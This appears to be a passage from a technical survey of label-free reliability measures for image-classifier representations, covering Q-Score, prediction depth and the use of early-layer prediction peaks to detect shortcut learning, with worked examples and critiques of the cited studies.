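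Their own method, *neighbourhood consistency*, did better than the norm in 11 of the 12 cases, with values from 0.17 to 0.37. It uses ten networks trained from different random starting points and finds each test image's 100 nearest neighbours in each network, from a fixed set of 5,000 images. An image scores high if the networks largely agree on its neighbours. This requires nine additional networks, although Park and colleagues later developed a version that imitates them by adding random noise to the weights of one network. The norm can still do better when the task changes. For SimCLR ResNet-18s trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, it followed reliability more closely than neighbourhood consistency did.

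AUROC can be put on a similar scale. Galil and colleagues explain that 2 × AUROC − 1 is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction that are ranked in the right order, minus the share ranked in the wrong order. For Q-Score this is 0.14 to 0.30 on ImageNet-1K and 0.24 to 0.46 on ImageNet-100. These values overlap with those of the norm and of neighbourhood consistency, but the datasets differ, and ranking images by a continuous measure of reliability is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones. The values give no reason to think that Q-Score is better than the norm, which can be computed in one line of code without choosing features.

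These results all concern images similar to the training data, and predicting errors on new kinds of images is harder. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) trained networks on ImageNet and applied them to photographs of bird species, cars and products that were not in the training data. It tested how well each of eleven uncertainty scores predicted when an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the wrong class. The best average AUROC was 0.569. Even a network trained with labels for the new classes reached only 0.68 using its own class probabilities, so Q-Score's figures on ImageNet-100 are respectable for this kind of problem.

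The embedding norm of a self-supervised network was among the scores that did badly in this benchmark. This is weak evidence against the norm, because the formula as printed assigns higher uncertainty to longer vectors, and Draganov and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Neither Kirchhof and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested Q-Score.

### Training a network to raise its Q-Score

Kalibhat and colleagues also used Q-Score as part of a training objective, continuing the training of existing networks while encouraging higher scores. For SimCLR, the earlier version of the paper writes this as

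$$\max_\theta \ \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\Big[\ell_i + \lambda_1\,\mathbf{1}[Q_i<\alpha]\,Q_i\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $N$ is the number of images in the batch, each with two altered copies, and $\ell_i$ is SimCLR's usual objective for copy $i$. The second term rewards an increase in $Q_i$ only while it is below the threshold $\alpha$. An image that already has a high score has no further effect through this term.

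A network could increase this reward without learning anything. If it made one discriminative feature very large for every image and the others close to zero, every image would have a Q-Score near 1, but that feature would no longer distinguish one image from another. The final version therefore adds a penalty, with its own weight $\lambda_2$, on features that become highly active across too many images. SimCLR's usual objective also discourages this, since it favors different representations for different images.

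Kalibhat and colleagues tuned the two weights on SimCLR, first $\lambda_1$ and then $\lambda_2$, by comparing probe accuracy at several values. They chose 0.0001 for both. This tuning used labels, although the added terms use none during training.

They trained networks for 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) with the added terms, and control networks for 50 more epochs without them. The largest reported gain on ImageNet-100 was BYOL's, from 80.88% to 86.72%, or about 30% fewer probe errors. The paper does not say outright that its "baseline" accuracies are from the control networks. If they are from the networks before the extra training, some of the gain may come from training longer.

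BYOL's relative improvement of 7.2% on ImageNet-100 is also unusual. The January 2023 version of the paper reports an average of 1.8% over six methods and five datasets. An earlier version compares SimCLR's accuracy class by class. Accuracy stayed the same or rose in 83 of the 100 classes, and Kalibhat and colleagues describe the losses in the others as insignificant.

Results were mixed on datasets that the networks had not been trained on. Average accuracy across these datasets rose for all eight methods, but the gains ranged from 0.02 to 2.76 percentage points, with a mean of about one point. Accuracy also fell in some individual cases, such as one network's drop from 54.07% to 51.08% on a set of textures. In an earlier set of experiments, SwAV's accuracy rose from 10.63% to 16.17% on car models, while MoCo's fell from 45.70% to 44.11% on CIFAR-100. A general improvement in the features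 should have produced more consistent gains.

The extra training also made Q-Score worse at predicting errors. For SimCLR, its AUROC fell from 65.44% to 59.81%, a loss of more than a third of its margin over chance. This may be because the objective raises low scores whether or not the images become easier to classify, so a low score is no longer a reliable sign of a difficult image.

The fall in AUROC could also happen because training corrects the errors with the lowest scores. Suppose three misclassified images have scores of 1, 2 and 6, and four correctly classified ones have scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8. The correctly classified image has the higher score in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Training then raises the two lowest scores to 4.5 and 5.5, and the probe now classifies those images correctly. The only remaining error has a score of 6, which is higher than the scores of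 four of the six correctly classified images, so AUROC falls to 33% even though accuracy has improved.

The published figures do not show which explanation is right. In either case, an engineer who has trained a network to raise its Q-Score can no longer use the score as an independent check on that network. The rise in the probe's average confidence, which Kalibhat and colleagues found in all six networks they examined, is not an independent check either. Confidence can rise on wrong answers as well as right ones, so a higher average does not show whether the errors have become easier to find.

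### Do high scores come from the right features?

A high Q-Score could come from a core feature or from a shortcut. For example, a feature that responds to water might be highly active in a moderate share of images and so count as discriminative, even if the task is to recognise birds. To see which kind was involved, Kalibhat and colleagues used Salient ImageNet, which provides ImageNet images with masks marking the core features of each class. They made heatmaps of the regions that activate an image's highly active features and measured their overlap with the masks.

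The Q-Score paper reports that highly active features correspond strongly to core attributes, and that training with Q-Score increased the overlap between the two for all the self-supervised networks tested. This is some evidence against the worry about shortcuts on ordinary ImageNet photographs. But a heatmap shows where a feature responds, which doesn't always reveal what it responds to. A feature that is active on a bird's body might encode its shape or only its colour, and colour may stop being useful in another collection of images. A direct test would change the backgrounds and check whether Q-Score still separates right answers from wrong ones.

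Kalibhat and colleagues write that their results "only indicate an association" between these properties and accuracy, and they claim no causal relationship. Their examples suggest a common cause. In some misclassified images, the physical attribute that a feature normally detects is hidden or missing. If a bush hides a zebra's stripes, their absence from the photograph both keeps the stripe feature weak and makes the probe more likely to make a mistake. The low score then reflects a hard image, and even a network with perfect features could give that image a low score.

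The training experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the network and then measures accuracy. But it does not isolate the effect of a higher Q-Score, since the added terms alter the whole representation and accuracy may have improved for another reason. A control that made representations sparser without selecting discriminative features would help distinguish between these explanations.

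### From images to whole networks

Kalibhat and colleagues do not test whether average Q-Score can rank networks, or checkpoints of one network, by quality. No later study appears to have done so either. Their AUROC figures cannot show this, because they reflect only how Q-Score ranks images within each network.

The extra training is the closest thing to a test on checkpoints, and accuracy generally rose in the networks it trained to have higher scores. But that training raised the scores directly, so it does not show that average Q-Score would follow accuracy in ordinary training. One could test this by saving checkpoints from several ordinary training runs, including some in which accuracy falls, and computing the Spearman correlation between average Q-Score and the accuracy of a fresh probe. Arputharaj and colleagues make similar comparisons across networks for other label-free measures.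 For Q-Score, the test would need to be run both with the original set of discriminative features and with a new set for each checkpoint.

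## Prediction depth: the layer at which an answer settles

*Prediction depth* measures how early in a network its final answer for an image becomes fixed. It uses representations from the whole network, whereas Q-Score uses only the last one before the head. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced it as a measure of how difficult an image is for a given network. In the paper's small image classifiers, answers that settled early were more often right, and retrained networks were more likely to repeat them. But an answer that settles early can still be wrong, because prediction depth measures only how stable the answer is across layers.

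### From a row of probes to a number

The method needs a trained classifier and its labelled training set. Baldock and colleagues choose a series of points in the network, from the raw pixels to the output of the *softmax*, the last step, which turns the class totals into probabilities. At each point they build a k-NN probe, which takes a vote among the 30 nearest training images. The prediction depth is the number of the earliest probe from which all the probes agree with the network's final answer:

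$$\text{depth}(x) = \min\{\,\ell : p_m(x) = \hat{y}(x) \text{ for all } m \ge \ell\,\}.$$

Here $p_m(x)$ is the answer of probe $m$ for image $x$, and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's final answer. The table shows four hypothetical images for a network with six probes. The final answer is "cat" for all four.

| Image | Probe 0 (pixels) | Probe 1 | Probe 2 | Probe 3 | Probe 4 | Probe 5 (softmax) | Depth |
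|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | cat | dog | cat | cat | cat | 3 |
| B | dog | cat | dog | cat | dog | cat | 5 |
| C | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | 5 |
| D | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 |

Image B differs from image A only at probe 4, but its depth is 5 instead of 3 because depth depends only on where the last disagreement occurs. Such a flip may not mean much. If the vote at probe 4 was 16 for cat and 14 for dog, changing two votes from cat to dog would reverse it. Image C has the same depth as B, although three of B's probes gave the final answer and only one of C's did.

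An image gets no depth if the prediction of the probe at the softmax differs from the network's own. This happened for fewer than one image in 10,000, and never in most of the networks.

The scale of prediction depth depends on where the probes are. In the 2021 study, depth runs from 0 to 14 in the VGG16 architecture and from 0 to 10 in ResNet18, where most steps span a block of two convolutional layers. A depth of 5 therefore means different things in the two networks, and Baldock and colleagues rescale depths to run from 0 to 1 when they compare architectures visually.

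### Choosing the target and the probe

Baldock and colleagues compare the probes with the network's answer, though they considered using the true label. With the true label, a misclassified image might never settle, so the definition would need a separate rule for mistakes. Using the network's answer gives almost every image a depth, including images without a known label, but the calculation then uses no information about whether the answer is right.

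Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was another candidate for the probes. On CIFAR-10, it could perfectly separate the training images by class after the first convolution of VGG16. With such probes, nearly every training image would have a depth of 0 or 1, so the measure would not distinguish easy training images from hard ones. A linear probe can separate the classes even when the images of a class don't lie close together, because it has a separate weight for each of the many thousands of numbers in an early layer. The k-NN probes were less accurate in the layers before the classes had formed clusters.

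Prediction depth is the layer at which an image's neighbours come to share its final class, which may be well after the layer where a linear classifier could first identify that class. For instance, if lighting dominates the distances in an early layer, the k-NN probes may not settle until later layers have reduced its effect.

Another option was to leave an image out of the training set, train networks with different numbers of layers, and find how many layers it takes to classify the image correctly. This takes a lot of compute, and Baldock and colleagues point out that networks of different depths learn differently, so one image can be easier than another for a shallow network but harder for a deep one.

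The study places its VGG16 and MLP probes just before the step that replaces negative values with zero, because probe accuracy was higher there than just after it. The number of neighbours, k, mattered less than probe placement. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, changing k from 30 to 10 or 3 altered probe accuracy about as much as retraining the network from a different random starting point. That test averaged accuracy over many images, so the depth of an individual image could still change with k if one of its late votes is close.

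### The networks behind the evidence

The study covers three architectures and four datasets. ResNet18 and VGG16 are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third architecture is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with seven hidden layers of 2,048 units, which treats the image as a list of numbers. The datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing).

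For each of the 12 combinations, Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, holding out a random 10% of the training images for validation each time. They trained another 25 on the full training set, for a total of 3,300 networks across all combinations. An image was in the validation set for about 25 of the 250 networks and in the training set for the other 225. Each image therefore has two average prediction depths, one as a training image and one as an unseen image.

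Baldock and colleagues trained their networks without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding randomly cropped or mirrored copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 and VGG16 both reached 83% accuracy and the MLP reached 59%, while a ResNet18 can reach about 95%. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were 56% for ResNet18, 45% for VGG16 and 29% for the MLP. Baldock and colleagues expect, but did not test, that augmentation would affect some images more than others without changing the overall patterns, and that the same patterns would appear in larger networks and other tasks.

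### Early answers are more repeatable

The measure passed two basic checks. Average depth in ResNet18 was lowest for Fashion MNIST, followed by SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which matches how hard these tasks seem. Within a dataset, the training images with depth 0 were typical members of their class, while those whose predictions settled only at the softmax were confusing or mislabeled.

Depths also correlated between networks with different random starting points and between architectures. The correlation was stronger between the two convolutional networks than between VGG16 and the MLP. This suggests that depth depends partly on the image and partly on the kind of network.

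Many of these results average over many networks, so it is less clear how far one can trust the depth of a single image from a single network. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested other scores of example difficulty on CIFAR-10, such as how often an image is forgotten during training. It compared each score's average over five training runs with its average over five others. The median image's rank differed by 3–10% of the dataset, depending on the score, which is 1,500 to 5,000 places among 50,000 images. Harder images generally varied more. This test did not include prediction depth, but like some of the scores tested, prediction depth comes from a single trained network, and its dependence on the last disagreement gives no reason to expect it to be steadier.

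The central result of the 2021 study is that agreement among retrained networks on an image has a lower bound, which falls linearly as the image's average depth increases. Baldock and colleagues measured agreement as the share of networks that chose the *consensus class*, the class that most networks chose when the image was unseen. Nearly all the networks agreed on images with low depths, while agreement on deeper images could be low, although the bound also allows full agreement. The slope of the line varied with the dataset.

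Part of this pattern follows from the definition. Probe 0 uses raw pixels, so for a fixed training set it assigns an image the same class, say "ship", for every network. Any network in which the image has depth 0 must also predict "ship". If the average depth over many networks is 0.2, at most 20% of them can have a depth of 1 or more, so at least 80% predict "ship". In general, agreement is at least 1 minus the average depth. This bound is uninformative once the average depth reaches 1, but the observed pattern extends far beyond that, so most of it is an empirical finding about how networks behave.

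Baldock and colleagues also tested the relation without averaging depth. They took each test image's depth from one ResNet18 and measured agreement among 24 others. Images with lower depth in the single network had higher average agreement among the others. Depth from one network can therefore help identify groups of images whose answers are likely to change with retraining, even if individual values are noisy.

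### Agreement is not correctness

Unseen images with a low depth were also more likely to be classified correctly in all four datasets. The study reports average accuracy at each depth but no AUROC, so it does not show whether depth separates right answers from wrong ones better than Q-Score does.

Some wrong answers also settle early. At low prediction depth, a high share of networks answered correctly when the consensus class was right, but very few did when it was wrong, because most agreed on the same wrong class. If 90% of networks call a bird an airplane, at most 10% can be right. Low depth is therefore evidence that an answer is repeatable, but it is evidence of correctness only to the extent that repeatable answers are usually right for that kind of image.

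Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, built DifficultyEyes, a visual tool that shows prediction depth next to two other kinds of difficulty. One is how often an image's nearest neighbours in pixel space have a different label. The other is how often people disagree with the label, based on about 50 human judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Meng et al. applied the tool to a VGG16 with 89.93% accuracy.

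Most of the images that were easy by all three measures showed airplanes or ships. The network classified most of the easy images correctly, but it misclassified some from the earliest layers onwards. One was a truck without a cabin, which it classified as a ship at a very low prediction depth. Another was an airplane seen directly from the side, with its wings hard to make out. Most of its airplane neighbours in the early layers were shown from an oblique angle. Meng and colleagues suggest that the unusual view caused the mistake, but say that such explanations need further testing.

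Conversely, they also found images that were easy for people and similar to others of their class, but whose predictions settled only in late layers. Some had cluttered backgrounds or contained text. In a few photographs of airplanes, the neighbours suggested that the network had mistaken a vapour trail for a bird's neck or leg, or for the branch a bird was sitting on. Prediction depth is useful for examining cases like these because the neighbours at each layer show where the answer changed and which training images were nearby.

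This kind of inspection can take a lot of memory and computation. The first convolutional layer of a standard VGG16 produces 65,536 numbers for a CIFAR image, so storing that layer's output for 50,000 training images takes about 13 gigabytes. Meng and colleagues reduced both demands by compressing the representations to their principal components and using an approximate search for neighbours. Either step could change the result of a close vote and therefore an image's depth.

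### The order of learning

Images with low depth also tend to settle early in training. Baldock and colleagues define the iteration at which a network *learns* an image as the training step after which the network's answer never changes. As with depth, the settled answer can be wrong. For unseen images in VGG16, they report correlations between depth and the iteration learned of 0.83 on CIFAR-100, 0.79 on Fashion MNIST, 0.77 on SVHN and 0.70 on CIFAR-10.

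The parallel between training time and layer depth is clearer in an experiment where VGG16 was trained on CIFAR-10 with random labels on 40% of the training images. Early in training, the network tended to classify a mislabelled image by its original class, such as "frog" for a frog relabelled "truck". Later it learned the random labels. The k-NN probes of the finished network showed a similar sequence across layers. In earlier layers, a mislabelled frog tended to have frogs as neighbours, and in later layers its neighbours increasingly shared its random label.

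Baldock and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that early layers generalise while later layers memorise. More recent evidence from a larger network is consistent with that finding. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with its correct labels. They also gave each training image a fixed random label and trained a small classifier after each block to predict it. The random labels did not affect the network itself. Because they are unrelated to what the images show, a classifier can learn them only if the representation distinguishes individual images.

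The classifier got almost none of the random labels right after the first block, but its accuracy was high in the later blocks and reached about 70% at the last layer by the end of training. Particular training images were therefore easier to single out from deeper representations. This fits late memorisation, but it does not establish that a late answer for an ordinary image comes from memory, because a layer can contain details specific to each image while the head uses features that the whole class shares.

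### Margins, and an attempt to change depth

If an answer settles early, it is also usually harder to overturn. The *output margin* is the gap between the two highest class totals. The *input margin* is the size of the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the answer. Baldock and colleagues approximate it by dividing the gap between two class totals by how quickly that gap changes as the pixels change:

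$$\gamma \approx \min_{j \ne i} \frac{|z_i - z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_i - z_j) \rVert}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the total for the predicted class and $z_j$ is the total for another class. Across 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10, a test image's average prediction depth had a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of its output margin and −0.69 with the logarithm of its input margin.

A correlation of −0.70 means that a straight-line fit to one quantity accounts for about half the variation in the other. Computing the output margin takes one run of the network and no stored training set, so anyone who wants to use depth to flag unreliable answers should first check that it adds information beyond the margin, which the 2021 study does not test.

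It does test whether training for a small margin also makes answers settle late. Standard training uses the *cross-entropy* loss, which keeps rewarding a network for becoming more confident after its answer is right. Baldock and colleagues replaced it with a zero-margin hinge loss, which gives no reward for further confidence once the correct class has the highest total. For correct class $i$ this is

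$$\sum_{j \ne i} \max(0,\; z_j - z_i).$$

The paper prints the difference the other way round, which would penalise right answers, but its description of the loss matches this version.

They also changed how the network learned. Standard training updates the weights after each small random batch of images, which adds noise. Full-batch training computes every update from all the images and takes very small steps. This is slow, so they trained a VGG16 on only two classes, horses and deer, with 4,096 training images. The table gives the results for all four combinations.

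| Loss and training method | Accuracy | Average output margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, small batches (control) | 87.6% | 16 |
| Cross-entropy, full batch | 86.7% | 11 |
| Zero-margin hinge, small batches | 83.9% | 0.06 |
| Zero-margin hinge, full batch | 69.5% | 0.0002 |

Only the last combination produced very late clustering. Its k-NN probes classified the training images accurately only in the final layers, which implies high prediction depths. Baldock and colleagues had predicted this from the link between margin and depth.

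The other rows make the explanation less certain. With small batches, the hinge loss cut the margin to less than 1/200 of the control's, but the classes did not cluster late, so a small margin is not enough by itself. The late-clustering network had also learned much less, judging by its accuracy against the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes. The very small steps may have left its earlier layers close to their random starting state, which would explain both the low accuracy and the late clustering. Baldock and colleagues acknowledge that many unknown factors may contribute and say they are only reporting the change they made and its outcome.

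### Four kinds of difficulty

Because a network usually fits its training labels, an image's prediction depth when it is in the training set shows how early in the network its neighbours share the label it was given. When the image is held out, the depth shows how early they share the class the network predicts without having seen that label. The two depths can differ greatly, and combining a low or high value of each gives four kinds of example. The table illustrates them with bird images from an experiment with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

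| Depth when unseen | Depth in training | Kind of example | Birds of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

An image that looks like a different class passes through the network much as an easy one does, except that its neighbours consistently belong to the wrong class. Mislabelled images behave this way if the network has not trained on them. For example, the prediction for an ordinary frog labelled "truck" settles early on "frog". If the network does train on the image, it must learn to group it with trucks, which happens only in late layers.

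For unseen images that are ambiguous without their labels, probes in the early layers tend to give the true class by moderate majorities, but later layers move the images towards a different class, and the network usually gets them wrong. Meng and colleagues saw something similar in their VGG16. In one group of images, the neighbours disagreed with the network's answer at every layer. Many of these images were cats, and the probes in the inner layers had consistently classified them as cats.

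For fully ambiguous images, early probes have low accuracy and close votes. Later layers move towards the consensus class, which is correct for a sizeable fraction of these images. Retrained networks often disagree about them.

The classification is useful because it separates examples that a single difficulty score would group together, such as a mislabelled frog and a rare bird. An engineer might want to relabel the frog and collect more pictures of the bird. But rare kinds of bird still share a category with blurred photographs, so removing all ambiguous images from a training set would also remove rare subgroups. An image that looks like a different class may have a wrong label, or it may be correctly labelled but unusual. Baldock and colleagues describe handling wrong labels without bias against rare subgroups as an open challenge.

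Sorting images this way also takes more than one network. Each training run gives only one of an image's two depths, because the image is either in the training set or outside it. The study obtained both by retraining hundreds of times with different splits.

### The jump from 25% to 98%

Early probes often give the right class for images that are ambiguous unless the label is given, so Baldock and colleagues tried using an early probe's answer instead of the full network's. They chose the 100 CIFAR-10 images that best fit this category. The full ResNet18 classified 25% of them correctly when they were unseen, while the k-NN probe at layer 4 classified 98% correctly.

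This result shows that later layers can undo a correct early grouping. One could not expect the same gain in use, because choosing the images required their labels. An image qualifies only if it has a low depth in training, so its neighbours share its true label from an early layer onwards. An early probe is then likely to give that label when the image is unseen too. The image must also have a high depth when unseen, so some late probe's prediction differs from the final answer. Together these conditions favour images for which the early probe is right and the final answer is wrong, which partly explains the large gap between 25% and 98%.

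For a new image without a label, only the depth as an unseen example is available. A high value could mean that the early layers are right and the later ones wrong, as with the ostriches, or that the image is fully ambiguous and the early layers give little indication of its class. Using layer 4 for every image with a high depth would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others. The possible benefit is also small, since correcting 73 more of these 100 images would raise accuracy across the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, when unseen, by only about 0.15 percentage points.

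Baldock and colleagues say that lowering prediction depth is not enough to ensure good accuracy. They expect, for example, that freezing a network's later layers would not make it generalise well. In the extreme case, a network that reproduced the pixel probe's answers would have a prediction depth of 0 for every image, but it would be no more accurate than comparing raw pixels.

Late memorisation is not always harmful. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that made the random labels harder to predict from a network's features, reducing the accuracy of those predictions to chance. With the penalty, the vision transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but a convolutional network's test accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell. The researchers suggest that memorising individual images can help when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of image.

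### Does depth match what people find hard?

Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, compared prediction depth with the time people need to recognise an image. They showed people 4,771 photographs of household objects for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and recorded the shortest time at which at least half of the viewers could name the object. They also computed the prediction depth of each image in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Images that people needed longer to recognise tended to settle in later layers. This extends the 2021 findings to a larger network and to a measure of difficulty based on human viewers instead of a network.

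However, the relation is not close. Mayo and colleagues combined depth with how early the network learned an image and how small a change to the pixels would fool it. A statistical model using these three measures sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with 47.7% accuracy, while random guessing would give 33%. Mayo and colleagues write in their introduction that the three measures account for about half of the variance in difficulty, but sorting accuracy does not measure the share of variance explained.

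*L-WISE* (2024) presents a method for helping people learn to recognise categories of images. It reports that the best predictor of which images people would get wrong was the score that an adversarially robust ResNet-50 gave to the correct class. This score predicted human errors in naming animals better than prediction depth, learning speed and resistance to pixel changes combined, and adding those measures to it brought no improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the score because it uses the image's correct label, while prediction depth does not. But when labels are available, as they are for choosing teaching examples, prediction depth appears to be a poor choice for predicting human errors.

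That comparison also uses a different version of depth from the original. *L-WISE* uses linear probes and describes depth as the earliest layer where a probe's answer matches the network's. Taken literally, this rule would give images A and B in the earlier example a depth of 1, because it ignores later changes of answer. A weak result for this version does not show exactly how well the k-NN version would have done.

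*Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of how vision networks fail on scientific images, uses prediction depth, computed with k = 25, as part of a broader difficulty score. The score is the average of depth and several other measures, including learning speed and how often the network forgets an image, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The paper argues that this captures different aspects of difficulty and avoids relying on one measure's biases. The average should be less sensitive to a single late flip, but it loses the distinction between the four kinds of example, because images that are hard for different reasons can have the same average.

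### Settling in networks for tables

Researchers have also applied the idea outside image recognition, including to language models in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025). The largest recent test, *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026), studied the 24 main layers of TabPFN-3 on 272 classification datasets. TabPFN-3 is a *tabular foundation model*, a network that receives a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row without further training.

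Their *stabilisation depth* is the earliest layer from which the predicted class stays the same as the final one, as in the 2021 definition. They apply the model's own output step to every layer instead of using k-NN probes. This step combines the labels of the labelled examples, weighting each by how well its example matches the new row, so it resembles a weighted nearest-neighbour vote.

For 72.2% of the rows, the answer settled early and stayed the same. Another 15.8% reached their final class, left it and later returned. For these rows, the final answer can first appear well before the layer where it settles, so the choice between the two definitions matters. Answers settled later on average for datasets where the model's final accuracy was lower. Rows whose answers changed repeatedly tended to lie closer to an example of another class than to one of their own, while the opposite was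 true of rows that settled early.

Even in rows whose answer had settled by layer 9 (counting from 0), the representations kept changing substantially in later layers, and the number of directions in which they varied fell sharply near the output. Prediction depth therefore describes only when the answer stops changing.

Average accuracy also continued to improve in later layers. When Gong and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each layer, it rose from 82.2% at layer 2 to 85.6% at layer 23, the last, on 72 of the datasets. Stopping at layer 13 reduced accuracy more on datasets where answers settled later. This suggests that stopping early on rows whose answers have already settled could save computation. But stabilisation depth cannot identify those rows in advance, because the remaining layers must be run to see whether the answer changes. Gong and colleagues say that a practical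 system would need another signal that is available while the network is running, such as the confidence of its current answer.

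## When an early answer rests on a shortcut

A network's prediction depths can fall even if its features have not improved. Baldock and colleagues found that early answers tend to be right and repeatable, but they used test images of the same kind as the training images. If the training images contain an easy shortcut, such test images contain it too. An answer that relies on the shortcut can then settle early, recur in retrained networks and usually be right, as long as the shortcut still works.

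Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Distribution Shift* how badly the inference can fail. They trained one VGG16 on Kuzushiji-MNIST (KMNIST), a set of small images of handwritten Japanese characters in ten classes, and another on copies with a white patch whose position indicated the class. The patch lowered the mean prediction depth from 5.25 to 1.06. On images without the patch, the first network was right about 98% of the time and the second about 8%, which is no better than guessing.

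### Looking for early peaks

Murali and colleagues propose plotting how many training images settle at each layer and treating a large peak in the early layers as a warning. They look for this peak in the first epochs of training, because networks tend to learn easy features first. A barely trained network's predictions are still uncertain for many images, so in two-class tasks they leave an image's depth undefined if the vote at any of the last three k-NN probes is between 40% and 60%.

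One test used photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. A ResNet-18 reached 97.2% accuracy on these training images, and the plot of its prediction depths peaked at layer 1. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, its accuracy was 59.9%. Murali and colleagues then trained a network on images with equal numbers of each animal on each background. Its answers settled in later layers, and its accuracy on the swapped images was 80.2%. Here the network with the higher prediction depths had the better features.

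The medical tests began with two collections of X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumonia. In both, the images of sick and healthy patients came mostly from different sources. DenseNet-121 networks trained on these collections had very high peaks in layers 1 to 4, although both diseases are hard for people to diagnose from an X-ray. Heatmaps of the early layers highlighted areas outside the lungs, which suggests that the networks were recognising the source of the image.

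The third collection, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), contains a shortcut that nobody planted. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, by inserting a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis but doesn't help identify untreated patients. After one epoch, the plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed during the rest of training, while the third grew as more images received a defined depth. Heatmaps linked the early peaks to drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network's AUROC was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons.

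These results show that an early peak can accompany a shortcut, but not how often datasets without shortcuts also have one, because all the second-epoch plots that Murali and colleagues present are from datasets with shortcuts. Images that will settle late often have no defined depth at that stage, so easy images dominate the plot whether or not a shortcut makes them easy. In the same study, handwritten digits (MNIST) with no planted shortcut have a mean depth of only 2.2.

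### Harmful and benign shortcuts

A network may also ignore a shortcut that is harder to learn than the core feature. Murali and colleagues call a shortcut *harmful* for a model if breaking its link with the label makes the training task harder for that model, and *benign* otherwise. They use mean prediction depth as one measure of difficulty.

To test the distinction, they joined pairs of pictures, with the core feature below and the shortcut above. Each picture predicted the label perfectly during training. They then blanked out the upper picture to see whether a ResNet-18 could still classify the lower one. The table gives average accuracy over four runs, with mean depths in brackets.

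| Shortcut | Core feature | Accuracy with both | Accuracy with shortcut blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion MNIST (3.9) | 99.9% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5) | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5) | 100.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 100.0% | 68.8% |

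Each task had two classes, so guessing gives 50%. The network barely relied on the shortcut when it was harder than the core feature, but learned almost nothing usable from the core feature when the shortcut was clearly easier. In the last row, where the two depths are close, accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues attribute this variation to different random starting points leading the network to learn different features.

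The same shortcut can be harmful for one model and benign for another. Suppose a white patch sits in the bottom left corner of every image of an even digit and the bottom right corner of every image of an odd one. An MLP can use the patch's position to tell even digits from odd ones, but a Deep Set can't, because this type of network processes pieces of the image separately and ignores their order.

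This definition is hard to apply to a network already in use because it requires comparing the task with a version in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. An engineer who could build that version would already know what the shortcut was. An early peak is only indirect evidence of the result of that comparison.

### The claimed link to usable information

Murali and colleagues explain the preference for easy shortcuts through *V-information*, the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined. The V stands for the family of permitted predictors. For a single image $x$ with label $y$, the gain is

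$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 p(y \mid x) - \log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the best predictor in the family gives the label after seeing the image, and $p(y)$ is the probability it gives without the image. V-information is the average gain. With two equally common classes, a predictor that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 gains 0.85 bits. One that gives it 0.1 loses 2.32 bits, so the gain for a single image can be negative.

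Their proposition is that if answers settle sufficiently earlier on data with a shortcut than on data without it, the shortcut data have more V-information for convolutional networks with $N$ layers. The proof makes four main assumptions:

1. From any layer onwards, the rest of the trained network extracts as much information about the label as any network of that size could.
2. The part of the network after some layer $K$ can do at least as well as a k-NN probe with 29 neighbours, and a k-NN probe can do at least as well as a linear classifier.
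3. Each layer adds at least $\tau$ and at most $\epsilon$ to the information that a k-NN probe can use.
4. At least a share $1-\psi$ of the shortcut images settle by layer $L$, and at least the same share of the clean images settle after layer $K$, with $L \le K$ and $\psi < 0.5$.

The proof then treats an image as settled once a k-NN probe gains at least $\delta$ from it. Shortcut images that settle by layer $L$ contribute at least $\delta$ each, and the layers from $L$ to $K$ add at least $\tau$ each. This gives a lower limit for the shortcut data:

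$$I_{\text{shortcut}} \ge (1-\psi)\delta + (K-L)\tau.$$

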